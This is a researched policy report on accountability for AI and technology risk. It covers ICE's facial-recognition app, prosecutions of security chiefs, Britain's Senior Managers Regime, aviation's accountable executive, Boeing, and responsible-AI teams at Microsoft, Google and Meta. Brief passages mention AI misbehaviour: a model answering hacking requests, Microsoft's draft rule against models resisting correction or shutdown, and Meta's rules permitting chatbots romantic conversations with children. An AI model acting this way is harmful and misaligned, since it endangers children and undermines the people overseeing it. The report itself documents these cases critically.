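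ICE began using the app in May 2025, a month after M-25-21 replaced M-24-10. The new memorandum required an impact assessment before a high-impact system went into use, but also gave agencies a year to document their safeguards. FedScoop reported that by January 2026, after eight months of use, ICE still hadn't finished the impact assessment, set up monitoring for harm, established a fail-safe or created a way to appeal. The signature accepting the risk belongs in that assessment, so ICE was using the app before completing the record of who had accepted its risks.

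| Step | Who had the role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | ICE | Wanted faster identification in the field |
| Clear for privacy | Privacy officers at ICE and CBP | Relied on existing documents |
| Accept the risk | The official who signs the impact assessment | Assessment unfinished eight months into use |
| Waive safeguards | DHS chief AI officer | FedScoop's reports mention no waiver |
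| Answer for compliance | The head of DHS, or officials with delegated responsibility | No named official in the published accounts |

Only the chief AI officer could have waived the safeguards, but ICE started using the app before completing them, apparently without needing a waiver. After April 3, ICE would have needed either a waiver or completed safeguards to keep using the app. DHS generally filled in the missing answers in July, so for about three months the public couldn't tell whether the department's high-impact systems complied.

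The chief AI officer for most of this period, Antoine McCord, was also the department's chief information officer. By July 2026 he was also acting director of its biometric identity office, according to GovCIO Media & Research. The official who could waive safeguards for facial recognition was therefore also running biometric services, which is the kind of conflict that a separate risk officer is supposed to avoid. There is no public evidence that this affected his decisions about Mobile Fortify.

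In September 2026, a month after McCord left, a revised DHS directive gave the chief AI officer much wider powers. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the limits in M-25-21 still apply, but the officer can waive department rules that go further. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that waivers never expire, that the officer doesn't have to disclose them to Congress or the public, and that the department's privacy and civil rights staff don't review them independently. As of October, it was unclear who held the post.

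If the app identifies the wrong person, ICE can blame CBP's matching system, and CBP can blame the agent who acted on the match. M-25-21 lets the department head delegate accountability for accepting the risk, but sets no personal penalty for an official who accepts it carelessly. It also says that it creates no rights for the public, so anyone ICE wrongly detained would have to rely on other laws. The memorandum's main sanction is that the agency must stop using the system, and the agency's own officials decide whether it complies.

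## Personal liability for security chiefs and senior managers

In other fields, people have lost jobs, paid fines and faced prison over a company's failures, personal consequences that the federal AI rules lack. American authorities have pursued specialists, most visibly security chiefs after data breaches. Britain's financial regulators and America's aviation regulator start instead with the executives who control an activity, and require companies to name them before anything goes wrong.

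A security chief, usually called the chief security officer or chief information security officer, protects a company's systems and data. The job resembles an AI risk officer's, since other people build and run the systems that create the risk. In a survey of 662 security chiefs covered by the trade publication MSSP Alert, 64% reported to a technology executive, such as the chief information officer, and the rest to someone else, such as the chief executive or general counsel. Most therefore work for someone who has deadlines to meet on the systems they are supposed to protect. Some have also taken on AI duties. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report growing CISO role poses risks for companies* quotes one American security chief who lists AI ethics among the subjects that "all end up on my desk".

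### Joe Sullivan at Uber

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating a 2014 breach in which a hacker had found a log-in key in publicly posted code and used it to download drivers' data. According to the appeals court's opinion, *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), Sullivan gave the FTC a presentation on Uber's security, testified at a hearing and supervised at least two of the company's official statements. In August 2016 he also became deputy general counsel.

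Two months later, hackers got in by a very similar route and took the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that they also stole the details of 57 million customers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which described the theft as research under a programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. Sullivan helped draft the agreement and told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed it, but he did not tell the general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't.

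Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that nobody had downloaded any data. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. A jury later convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony, and in 2023 a judge gave him three years' probation. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. His case ended on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court denied his petition for review in its *Order List* (2026).

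Sullivan had considerable authority over the decisions that led to his conviction. He helped arrange the deal with the hackers and approved what Uber told the FTC. The jury did not have to decide whether he had protected the data badly, so the case is a poor example of a specialist taking the blame for a breach. It better illustrates how responsibility can fail to reach the chief executive, since prosecutors did not charge Kalanick, who knew about the deal.

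Sullivan argued on appeal that the jury might have convicted him merely for staying silent, though he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The court did not decide whether silence alone would be enough to convict. It held that any juror who thought Sullivan had withheld information to obstruct the FTC must also have thought that he caused Uber to break its own duty to disclose, which is a crime even if he had no such duty himself. Similar reasoning could apply to a risk officer who hides a bad test result from a regulator, even if the law places the duty to report on the company.

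### Timothy Brown at SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it emerged that hackers working for Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in its updates, which thousands of customers installed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown in October 2023. Brown ran the security group as a vice-president before the attack and became chief information security officer afterwards. The SEC alleged that he knew about serious weaknesses while the company misled investors about its security.

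In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about how SolarWinds had disclosed the attack. He also rejected the SEC's theory that the law requiring companies to have proper accounting controls covers cybersecurity. The main surviving claim was that a statement on SolarWinds' website had misrepresented its security practices. In July 2025 the two sides told the court they had agreed a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). That November the SEC dropped the case instead, on terms that prevent it from suing again over the same conduct. Its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), says the decision was discretionary and does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case.

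Brown's authority is harder to establish than Sullivan's. As head of security, he could influence what SolarWinds' website said about passwords and access controls. But he did not sign the company's main financial filings, and a security vice-president normally has to ask other executives for money and staff. When the SEC sued, a commentator told Bloomberg Law that security chiefs would now be personally accountable for misstatements "even if your name is not on the 10-K" (the annual report to investors). The SEC had also warned the company's finance chief that he might face charges, but Brown was the only individual it sued. He spent two years as a defendant, and no court ruled on whether he could have fixed the weaknesses.

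### Security chiefs and breaches

Holding security chiefs responsible for breaches makes more sense if they can prevent them, but there is little direct evidence that they can. The closest study, Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang's *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, found that breaches between 2003 and 2008 were less likely at companies with an IT executive in the top management team. A poster on an earlier version, *Information Risk Management and IT Executives’ Structural Status*, used 232 breaches at public companies. The estimated effect was 1.7 times its standard error, which is significant at the usual 5% level only in a test that assumes in advance that such executives don't make breaches more likely. An IT executive also runs the systems, so the result may apply more to line executives than to specialist security chiefs.

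*The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* more clearly supports placing accountability at the top of the company. It found fewer breaches from 2005 to 2017 at companies whose chief executive had IT expertise, and it argues that no single executive can control the risk alone. Like the earlier study, it counts only breaches that companies discovered and reported. Companies whose chief executives have IT expertise may also differ from others in ways that explain the result.

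*Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams* studies security chiefs at S&P 1500 firms, but its main finding is that companies with one on the top team innovate more, partly because they have lower security risk. Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, found that companies were more likely to promote a security chief to the top team after a data breach, or when competitors had done so. This could make the post look less effective than it is, as it could for sustainability officers at polluting companies.

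There is even less evidence on reporting lines. Gao found that the negative link between a company's attention to security and its operating income seemed weaker when the security chief reported outside the IT department, but that finding concerns profits rather than security. In *From Oversight to Resilience*, Varghese and Bui (2026) say there is limited evidence linking a security chief's reporting line to how well companies respond to incidents, and they are now using companies' annual filings to study it.

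The credit bureau Equifax shows why the best reporting line for a security chief isn't obvious. Before hackers stole data on more than 140 million Americans in 2017, the company's security chief reported to the head of the legal department. This made the post independent of IT, but congressional investigators criticised the resulting gap between the people who found security flaws and the people who had to fix them. According to Krebs on Security (2018), the security chief was later moved directly under the chief executive. Similarly, an AI risk officer outside the research department could be free to object to a launch but know little about what the researchers had found.

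### Two signatures in New York

New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in the state, makes the chief executive share the security chief's exposure to liability. Under its 2023 amendments, each company must file a notice by April 15 every year. In it, the company must either certify that it materially complied with the state's cybersecurity rules during the previous year, or admit that it did not, list the requirements it missed and give a timetable for meeting them. Both the highest-ranking executive and the security chief must sign the notice, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years.

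A chief executive who has signed the form can't easily claim later that security was someone else's responsibility. The security chief also gains some bargaining power, because a chief executive can leave a memo unread but has to discuss a refusal to sign. The option to admit non-compliance matters too, because without it both people would be under pressure to certify compliance falsely.

But signing a filing doesn't give a security chief the power to decide. The notice covers the previous year, and the security chief may have to sign for weaknesses that the chief executive refused to pay to fix. The rules address this indirectly by requiring the board or an equivalent body to confirm that management has provided enough resources. A similar annual notice for AI developers might discourage false claims about testing, but it would come months too late to delay an imminent launch.

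Sarbanes-Oxley certificates cover a company's controls as well as its accounts, and they offer a rough guide to whether such signatures carry useful information. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) estimates that breaches are 2.88% less common when those controls are effective. The paper calls its model "highly suggestive" and calls for more data before taking it further. Managers' reports of material weaknesses, the most serious kind, added no information in the same model. Even if the estimate is right, companies with good accounting controls may simply be better run.

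### How Britain's Senior Managers Regime works

After the 2008 crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, run it together.

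A bank must first identify the executives who hold the senior management functions that regulators define. These include the chief executive, the finance chief, the chief risk officer, the head of operations and the heads of important business areas. The bank must also assign someone to each specific responsibility that the regulators list. A responsibilities map then shows how the whole bank is managed, so that a gap between two executives' responsibilities is visible.

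Each executive also has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person is in charge of. The bank submits it when it asks the regulators to approve the appointment. The regulators consider the candidate's honesty, competence and finances, may hold an interview, and can refuse approval or attach conditions. Except for short-term cover, nobody may take up the job without approval, so a bank cannot give a large responsibility to someone too junior for it without the regulators reviewing the choice.

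Once in the job, the executive has a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the regulators' rules. To penalise someone under this duty, a regulator must show four things:

- the person was a senior manager at the time
- the bank broke a regulatory requirement
- the person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred
- the person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take

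Parliament originally required executives to prove that their steps were reasonable, but it reversed the burden of proof before the regime began. The regulator must now prove that the steps were unreasonable, so an executive who asked the right questions, got competent answers and acted on them should be safe from a penalty even if the bank suffers a large loss.

The chief risk officer also has a statement, but it covers the bank's risk controls. The head of lending remains responsible for the loans, however strong the risk officer is. When an executive leaves, the bank must give the successor the relevant information and update the documents, and the regulators can still penalise the person who left. If an AI developer under such a regime closed its risk post, it would have to submit revised statements showing who had taken over each duty, which would make it much easier to tell whether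 the duties had moved or lapsed.

Banks may cover an unexpected absence with someone the regulators have not approved, traditionally for up to 12 weeks. This rule would have made it difficult for Silicon Valley Bank to leave its chief risk officer's post vacant for so long, although the bank could have satisfied it with a poor replacement.

### Results and enforcement

The regulators' own evaluations are favourable. In a December 2020 PRA evaluation, about 95% of firms said that the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. This figure is weak evidence, because firms were telling their regulator what they thought of its rules. A 2019 FCA review of banks was less favourable about the conduct rules that apply to most staff. Firms often couldn't explain what a breach would look like in their own business. The regime reached all British banks at once, leaving no similar group of banks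 to compare them with, and nobody has shown convincingly that it reduced losses or misconduct.

Public penalties against senior managers have been rare. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 the FCA decided to ban and fine him for misleading it about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. Both cases concerned what Staley did personally, so they offer little evidence of how the regulators treat an executive who supervises an activity badly.

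In April 2018 TSB moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer at the time of the move, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage the supplier that ran the system. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough.

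Abarca was a specialist, but he was also the executive in charge of the work, and the regulators had approved him for it. He could have asked for better evidence before the move. But the board also approved the move, and no other executive paid a fine, so formal responsibility still fell one level below the chief executive. TSB's case closely resembles a launch in which the head of product accepts a reassuring summary of an ambiguous test.

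The small number of cases may mean that executives became more careful or that regulators find "reasonable steps" hard to disprove. It may also mean that the threat of liability works mainly through the approval process, where a candidate can withdraw without leaving a public record. The number of fines is consistent with all three explanations.

Current reforms aim to make the regime cheaper. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed cutting the number of roles that need advance approval and taking the certification rules for less senior staff out of legislation. The regulators proposed letting a stand-in stay in a role while they consider an application for approval, provided the firm submits it within 12 weeks, and giving firms longer to report some changes to statements of responsibilities. These changes would reduce delays, but if a bank fails just after a reorganisation, an outdated statement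 may not show who was responsible for what.

### A bank's use of AI

In a 2022 discussion paper, British regulators raised the idea of a separate senior management function for AI, but most respondents thought the existing functions were enough. The FCA took the same view in its 2024 update on AI. It explained that the head of operations is generally responsible for a large firm's technology and the chief risk officer for its risk controls, while the senior manager who runs a business area is responsible for any use of AI in it.

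Suppose a bank wants to use an AI system to set customers' credit limits, and a test suggests that the system may treat some groups unfairly. The head of retail lending is accountable for using the system in lending, the head of operations for running it reliably, and the chief risk officer for the process that tested it. If the head of retail lending launches the system without rerunning the test, the regulators can ask what that person knew and whether waiting would have been reasonable. The company that built the model has no senior managers under the regime unless it is also a regulated financial firm.

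In practice, responsibility is less clearly divided. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84% of firms had someone accountable for their approach to AI. But most firms named three or more people or bodies as accountable for individual uses, and 46% had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, often because another company had supplied it. An executive can't effectively control a system that nobody at the firm understands. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the FCA to explain more clearly what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm.

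### Aviation's accountable executive

American aviation rules go further in linking accountability to control. Airlines must have a safety management system, a formal method for finding hazards, judging the risks and checking that precautions work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended the requirement to charter operators and many aircraft manufacturers in 2024. Each company must name an accountable executive who, whatever other jobs they hold, has final authority over the operations, controls the money and staff those operations need, and retains ultimate responsibility for their safety performance.

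The conditions exclude most specialist safety officers, who can recommend that an airline ground a plane but don't set its budget. The accountable executive must sign the safety policy, regularly review safety performance and order improvements where it falls short. Other managers can do much of the work, including analysing hazards and monitoring precautions, but they report back to the executive, who can't delegate accountability. The company must also specify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. Airlines still need a director of safety, but the rules prevent the chief executive from treating that person as the owner of the risk.

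An AI developer that copied this arrangement would probably have to name its chief executive as the accountable executive. A risk officer could investigate the ambiguous test and recommend the ten-day delay, but the chief executive would answer for the launch and for whether the testers had enough people to rerun the test sooner. The FAA's rule sets no special fine for an accountable executive who does the job badly, but it has the advantage of naming someone who can fix the problem.

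### Boeing's chief safety post

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he later paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that he had misled investors. Prosecutors charged only one person over the MAX, a technical pilot named Mark Forkner who was accused of deceiving the FAA about the software, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

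In January 2021 Boeing appointed Mike Delaney as its first chief aerospace safety officer. It was also building a safety management system before the FAA required manufacturers to have one. Congress had ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture, and the FAA appointed a panel of 24 experts. They studied more than 4,000 pages of documents and conducted over 250 interviews. Their report, published in February 2024, made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

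The panel found that Boeing's written system followed international and FAA standards, but that many employees didn't understand their part in it. It described a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Procedures were complicated and kept changing, and some employees doubted that the new system would last. Boeing had reorganised the management of engineers who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf, which reduced the opportunities to punish them for raising concerns. But managers could still influence the engineers' pay and layoff ranking.

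Seven weeks before the report, a panel covering an unused door had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that four bolts were missing and that Boeing had no record of its workers removing the panel during production. They later blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight in its factory. A chief safety officer cannot check every bolt, and three years may be too short to change a company of that size. The experts also did not compare Boeing with how it would have performed without the post. Still, the findings are strong evidence that a senior appointment and a well-written system can exist for years without affecting how employees do their work.

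The consequences of Boeing's door panel failure fell mainly on executives who controlled production. In March 2024 the head of commercial aircraft left immediately, and the chief executive, Dave Calhoun, announced that he would leave by the end of the year. Airlines and investors had been pressing Boeing for change, so the two departures owe more to that pressure than to any rule about accountable executives.

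### Paperwork and concealment

Personal liability can make executives protect themselves instead of reducing the risk. An executive who must prove that their steps were reasonable has a reason to request more reports, copy in more lawyers and avoid writing down doubts. Security Magazine (2025) describes a survey by the technology company Fastly in which 93% of organisations had changed their policies in the previous year because of concerns about security chiefs' liability. Of the organisations surveyed, 38% promised closer scrutiny of their security disclosures, which could make those disclosures more accurate or just vaguer. But 41% gave security chiefs a larger part in strategic decisions at board level. A vendor's survey is weak evidence, but this one suggests that liability can give security chiefs more authority as well as more paperwork.

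The more serious danger is that security chiefs will be more tempted to hide breaches if they are punished whenever one occurs. Sullivan's case gives them a reason to disclose, because his crimes consisted of hiding a breach, and telling the FTC promptly would have kept him out of court. Which offence a law punishes therefore matters at least as much as who is liable. Penalising people for lying about a bad outcome, rather than for the outcome itself, encourages disclosure, provided there is a fair chance that the lie will come out.

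Gao's research gives some support to the idea that incentives affect disclosure. Among public companies that had suffered data breaches, those that paid their technology executives more notified investors sooner, and those that paid their other executives more notified them later. Cybersecurity experience on the board weakened the first effect and strengthened the second. The results concern pay, so they do not show what personal liability would do, but they suggest that the decision to disclose should not belong entirely to non-specialist executives, who may have more to lose from bad news.

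Aviation discourages concealment by treating honest reports differently from misconduct. Under a programme that has run since the 1970s, pilots and other staff who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid an FAA penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. An AI developer could protect a tester who reports a mistake in the same way, while still penalising an executive who suppresses the report. Such protection can fail inside a company. At Boeing, the expert panel found that employees were confused by the several reporting channels and often preferred to tell their own manager, who might have to answer for the delay a safety report would cause.

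## Responsible AI offices at Microsoft, Google and Meta

At an AI company, the manager who hears a safety concern has often promised a launch date. Microsoft, Google and Meta all created specialist teams for "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on unfairness, privacy, safety and other harms. All three later moved, shrank or closed some of those teams.

### Microsoft's office and its chief

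Natasha Crampton has led Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI since 2019 as the company's first Chief Responsible AI Officer, according to *Natasha Crampton*, a profile from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU. She still had that title in September 2026, when she wrote for Microsoft's *responsible AI* blog. Her office sets the company's internal rules. Product teams must also notify it of sensitive uses, which could affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights, according to Microsoft's entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's Chief Product Officer of Responsible AI, has a team that builds tests and technical safeguards for use across the company, according to Microsoft's *Sarah Bird* profile.

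Microsoft has described the office's reporting line in two ways. Its article *Responsible AI* says that the office "reports into" the board of directors. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* says only that responsible AI leaders regularly engage with a board committee. It also describes quarterly meetings with a Responsible AI Council, which includes senior executives from every part of the business and is led by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Regular meetings with directors give Crampton a way around an obstructive executive, but they protect her much less than if the board decided her pay and whether she kept her job.

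Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, about ten every working day, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. To cope with the volume, employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then assigns the requirements the product must meet. Microsoft has added quality checks, but the product team's own answers still largely determine how closely the product is reviewed.

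The transparency report describes the generative AI reviews as a way for teams to get expert guidance. The number of launches the reviewers delayed would therefore be a better measure of their power than the number of reviews, which shows how busy they are. Microsoft does sometimes give up features over responsible AI concerns. In June 2022, when it published a new version of its responsible AI rules, it announced that it would withdraw face analysis tools that were supposed to infer people's emotions.

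### Who approves a Microsoft launch

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out a more formal procedure for the most capable models. Microsoft first runs general tests of skills such as reasoning and software engineering. If a model does well enough, evaluators rate its dangerous capabilities low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that lower its rating to medium or low before launch. Staff then write a recommendation arguing that the safeguards are adequate, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk and that Microsoft can release the model securely.

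The "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, "or their delegates", make the final decision. They must also judge whether the recommendation is a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. The framework requires the Chief Responsible AI Officer to review changes to the framework, but does not name her as the person who approves launches. Either she or a much more junior manager could be a delegate. Unless Microsoft records each delegation, it will be hard to establish afterwards who was accountable for a launch.

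In the launch example, the ambiguous hacking test might put the model on the border between medium and high risk. Whoever decides the rating has a great deal of influence, because a medium rating lets the launch go ahead with ordinary safeguards. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk sufficiently, but that commitment doesn't settle whether an uncertain result justifies a ten-day rerun.

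Approval procedures also work only if teams wait for an answer. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft initially denied this, then confirmed it to the New York Times in 2024 and said that the board had later approved the tests.

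### The ethics team that closed

Microsoft kept Crampton's office when it closed a separate ethics and society team in March 2023. *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023) reported that this left the company without a dedicated team to tie its principles closely to product design. The team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, mostly by moving people to other jobs. According to 80 Level's *Microsoft has reportedly laid off the entire ethical AI team*, John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, told the remaining members that the team was "evolving". They learned on a video call five months later that it was closing.

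In a recording described in Fortune's *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023), Montgomery explained the reorganisation to staff by citing "very, very high" pressure from Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get the latest models to customers quickly. Scott was also one of the two executives overseeing the Responsible AI Council, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023).

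Before it closed, the ethics team warned that an image generator built on OpenAI's technology could hurt artists by imitating their styles. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool without the remedies they had proposed, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to their concerns. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without knowing what the team asked for and what the product managers did about it.

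Microsoft also said its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* for 2024 supports this, counting 350 people in the company's responsible AI community in mid-2023 and more than 400 by the end of the year. But many of them also had other work, and in May 2023 Crampton put the number of full-time specialists at 129. A company can employ more people on responsible AI and still lose the few who worked alongside designers and argued about a particular product.

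### The 2026 draft code

Microsoft's newest rules come from the division that builds its models. That division, Microsoft AI, published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on September 14, 2026. Mustafa Suleyman leads both the division and its superintelligence team, according to Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He described the 37-page draft as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

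*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code forbids models from helping with cyberattacks or resisting correction or shutdown by authorised people. Users and the businesses that deploy the models can't override these limits. Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation on the draft and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

The code's chain of command determines whose instructions a model should follow. The Executive Officers still approve models for launch under the Frontier Governance Framework. The code could help with the ambiguous hacking test, because a model that is supposed to refuse such requests has clearly failed if it answers them. Under the three lines scheme, it makes sense for Suleyman's division to own these rules, provided someone outside it checks whether the models follow them.

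### Google's reviewers and councils

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse military drone footage, and the company responded by publishing AI principles. A Responsible Innovation team reviewed projects against these principles, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. Google also appointed an outside advisory council in March 2019 but dissolved it about a week later after protests over its members.

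Google sometimes lost business because of its internal reviews. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud unit had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to. After weeks of discussion, the unit had concluded that the system might reproduce biases in past lending.

Google's ethics researchers were in a weaker position than its reviewers. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the Ethical AI research team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI research under Marian Croak, an engineering vice-president. The day after announcing this, it fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

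Google reorganised both groups in 2024. Wired reported in January that the company was splitting up the Responsible Innovation team, which had about 30 people and had carried out more than 500 reviews the previous year. Most of the team's work went to the trust and safety department, which deals with abuse of Google's products. In February, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people after the chatbot produced historically inaccurate images. In April the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, to bring them closer to where Google builds its models.

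Google DeepMind described two internal councils in 2025. The Responsibility and Safety Council, led by the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the head of responsibility, Helen King, reviews projects against Google's principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, studies risks from AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, and recommends safeguards. Under DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, a model that reaches a listed level of dangerous capability can go on general release only after a suitable governance body accepts the case that it is safe. On paper, this gives the body the power to block a release, but it is harder to say who is accountable when the members of a council share that power.

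Outsiders also can't easily see how the councils use this power. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before it published a model card, the document that summarises a model's tests and limits. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its international safety commitments. Google said it was honouring them. Because the model card was late, nobody outside Google could check the safety case at launch, though the review itself may still have been done on time.

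Google's reviewers also have fewer explicit bans to cite since February 2025, when the company removed from its AI principles the list of uses it would not pursue, such as weapons. To oppose a project the list would have ruled out, they now have to argue that its risks outweigh its benefits.

### Meta after the dispersal

Meta closed two specialist teams in just over a year. The first, Responsible Innovation, had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and other staff who advised product teams on possible harms. The Wall Street Journal reported its closure in September 2022. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said these staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

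Meta's Responsible AI team had little power even before the company broke it up. Business Insider reported that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before its projects could go ahead. The journalist Karen Hao, writing in MIT Technology Review in 2021, found that company leaders had steered it towards bias in algorithms and away from misinformation, where remedies might have slowed Facebook's growth. Breaking up the team removed a group that could raise concerns from outside the product organisation, though it probably could not have stopped a launch.

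Meta has since relied on senior managers for the largest risks and on product teams for many of the smaller ones. Its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, describes a central review of its most advanced models, led by senior decision-makers. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its privacy and safety risk assessments. For ordinary features, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and leave new or complicated ones to people. That October it cut jobs in its risk organisation as automated checks replaced manual reviews.

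Specialists could still take part in bad decisions. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules, which allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages, which a spokesman called erroneous. Because so many departments had approved the rules, no single executive was clearly accountable for them.

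| Company | Specialist staff | Reporting line | Who can hold a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Central office, with "champions" in product groups | Described as reporting to the board, or as engaging with one of its committees | Executive Officers or their delegates, for the most capable models |
| Google | Reviewers in trust and safety, researchers in Google DeepMind | Two separate divisions | Governance bodies, for models with listed dangerous capabilities |
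| Meta | Dispersed in 2023 | Mostly managers of generative AI products | Senior decision-makers, for the most advanced models |

### What specialists told researchers

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews and fieldwork with "ethics owners", people in Silicon Valley companies whose job was to handle ethical problems. Three beliefs common among their colleagues limited what they could do: that talented engineers could work out the right answer themselves, that ethical problems had technical solutions, and that the market determined what a company could afford to do. Ethics owners could introduce a checklist more easily than they could question whether a product should exist.

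Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Most organisations acted in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity, instead of looking for problems in advance. Staff often did responsible AI work on their own initiative and got little credit for it under their companies' performance measures.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues, gives the clearest account of the personal risks of working on AI ethics in technology companies. It draws on interviews with 25 people who do this work. They struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches, and found it hard to express ethical gains in the metrics their managers used. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from colleagues whose help they needed. Because they had no formal authority, they had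 to rely on persuasion and goodwill, and each objection could damage their relationships or careers. The risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds. Andrew Smart, a co-author of the paper, worked at Google.

Staff have found ways to work around this weakness. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports on interviews with 26 professionals, who presented ethical concerns as matters of regulation or product quality because product teams took those more seriously. This led to some changes, but concerns that were neither legal risks nor product defects were harder to raise.

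Other studies interviewed the people who build the systems. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI practitioners and found that dividing software into separate components encouraged them to see many ethical questions as someone else's job. Critics of risk officers fear this kind of disengagement, but here it came from the way companies divide technical work and could occur without any officer. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 industry researchers about how they assess the harm their work might do, and found that some chose not to consider it at all. The team then worked with 16 other researchers and practitioners to design an assessment form for researchers to fill in themselves.

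These samples are small, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. The researchers also rarely heard from the product managers who refused specialists' requests, and who might have had good reasons. Still, several separate research teams found specialists who were responsible for a problem but had little power over the product. None of the studies measured whether products were safer where specialists had more authority.

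### Nearer to the decision

The companies' best argument for spreading specialists through product teams is that specialists there can influence a product while it is still easy to change. A central reviewer may first see a model a week before launch, when a ten-day rerun would delay the release. A specialist on the team could have asked for a better test two months earlier. The contrast between workplace diversity staff and university diversity chiefs also supports this argument, since the workplace staff were probably closer to the decisions.

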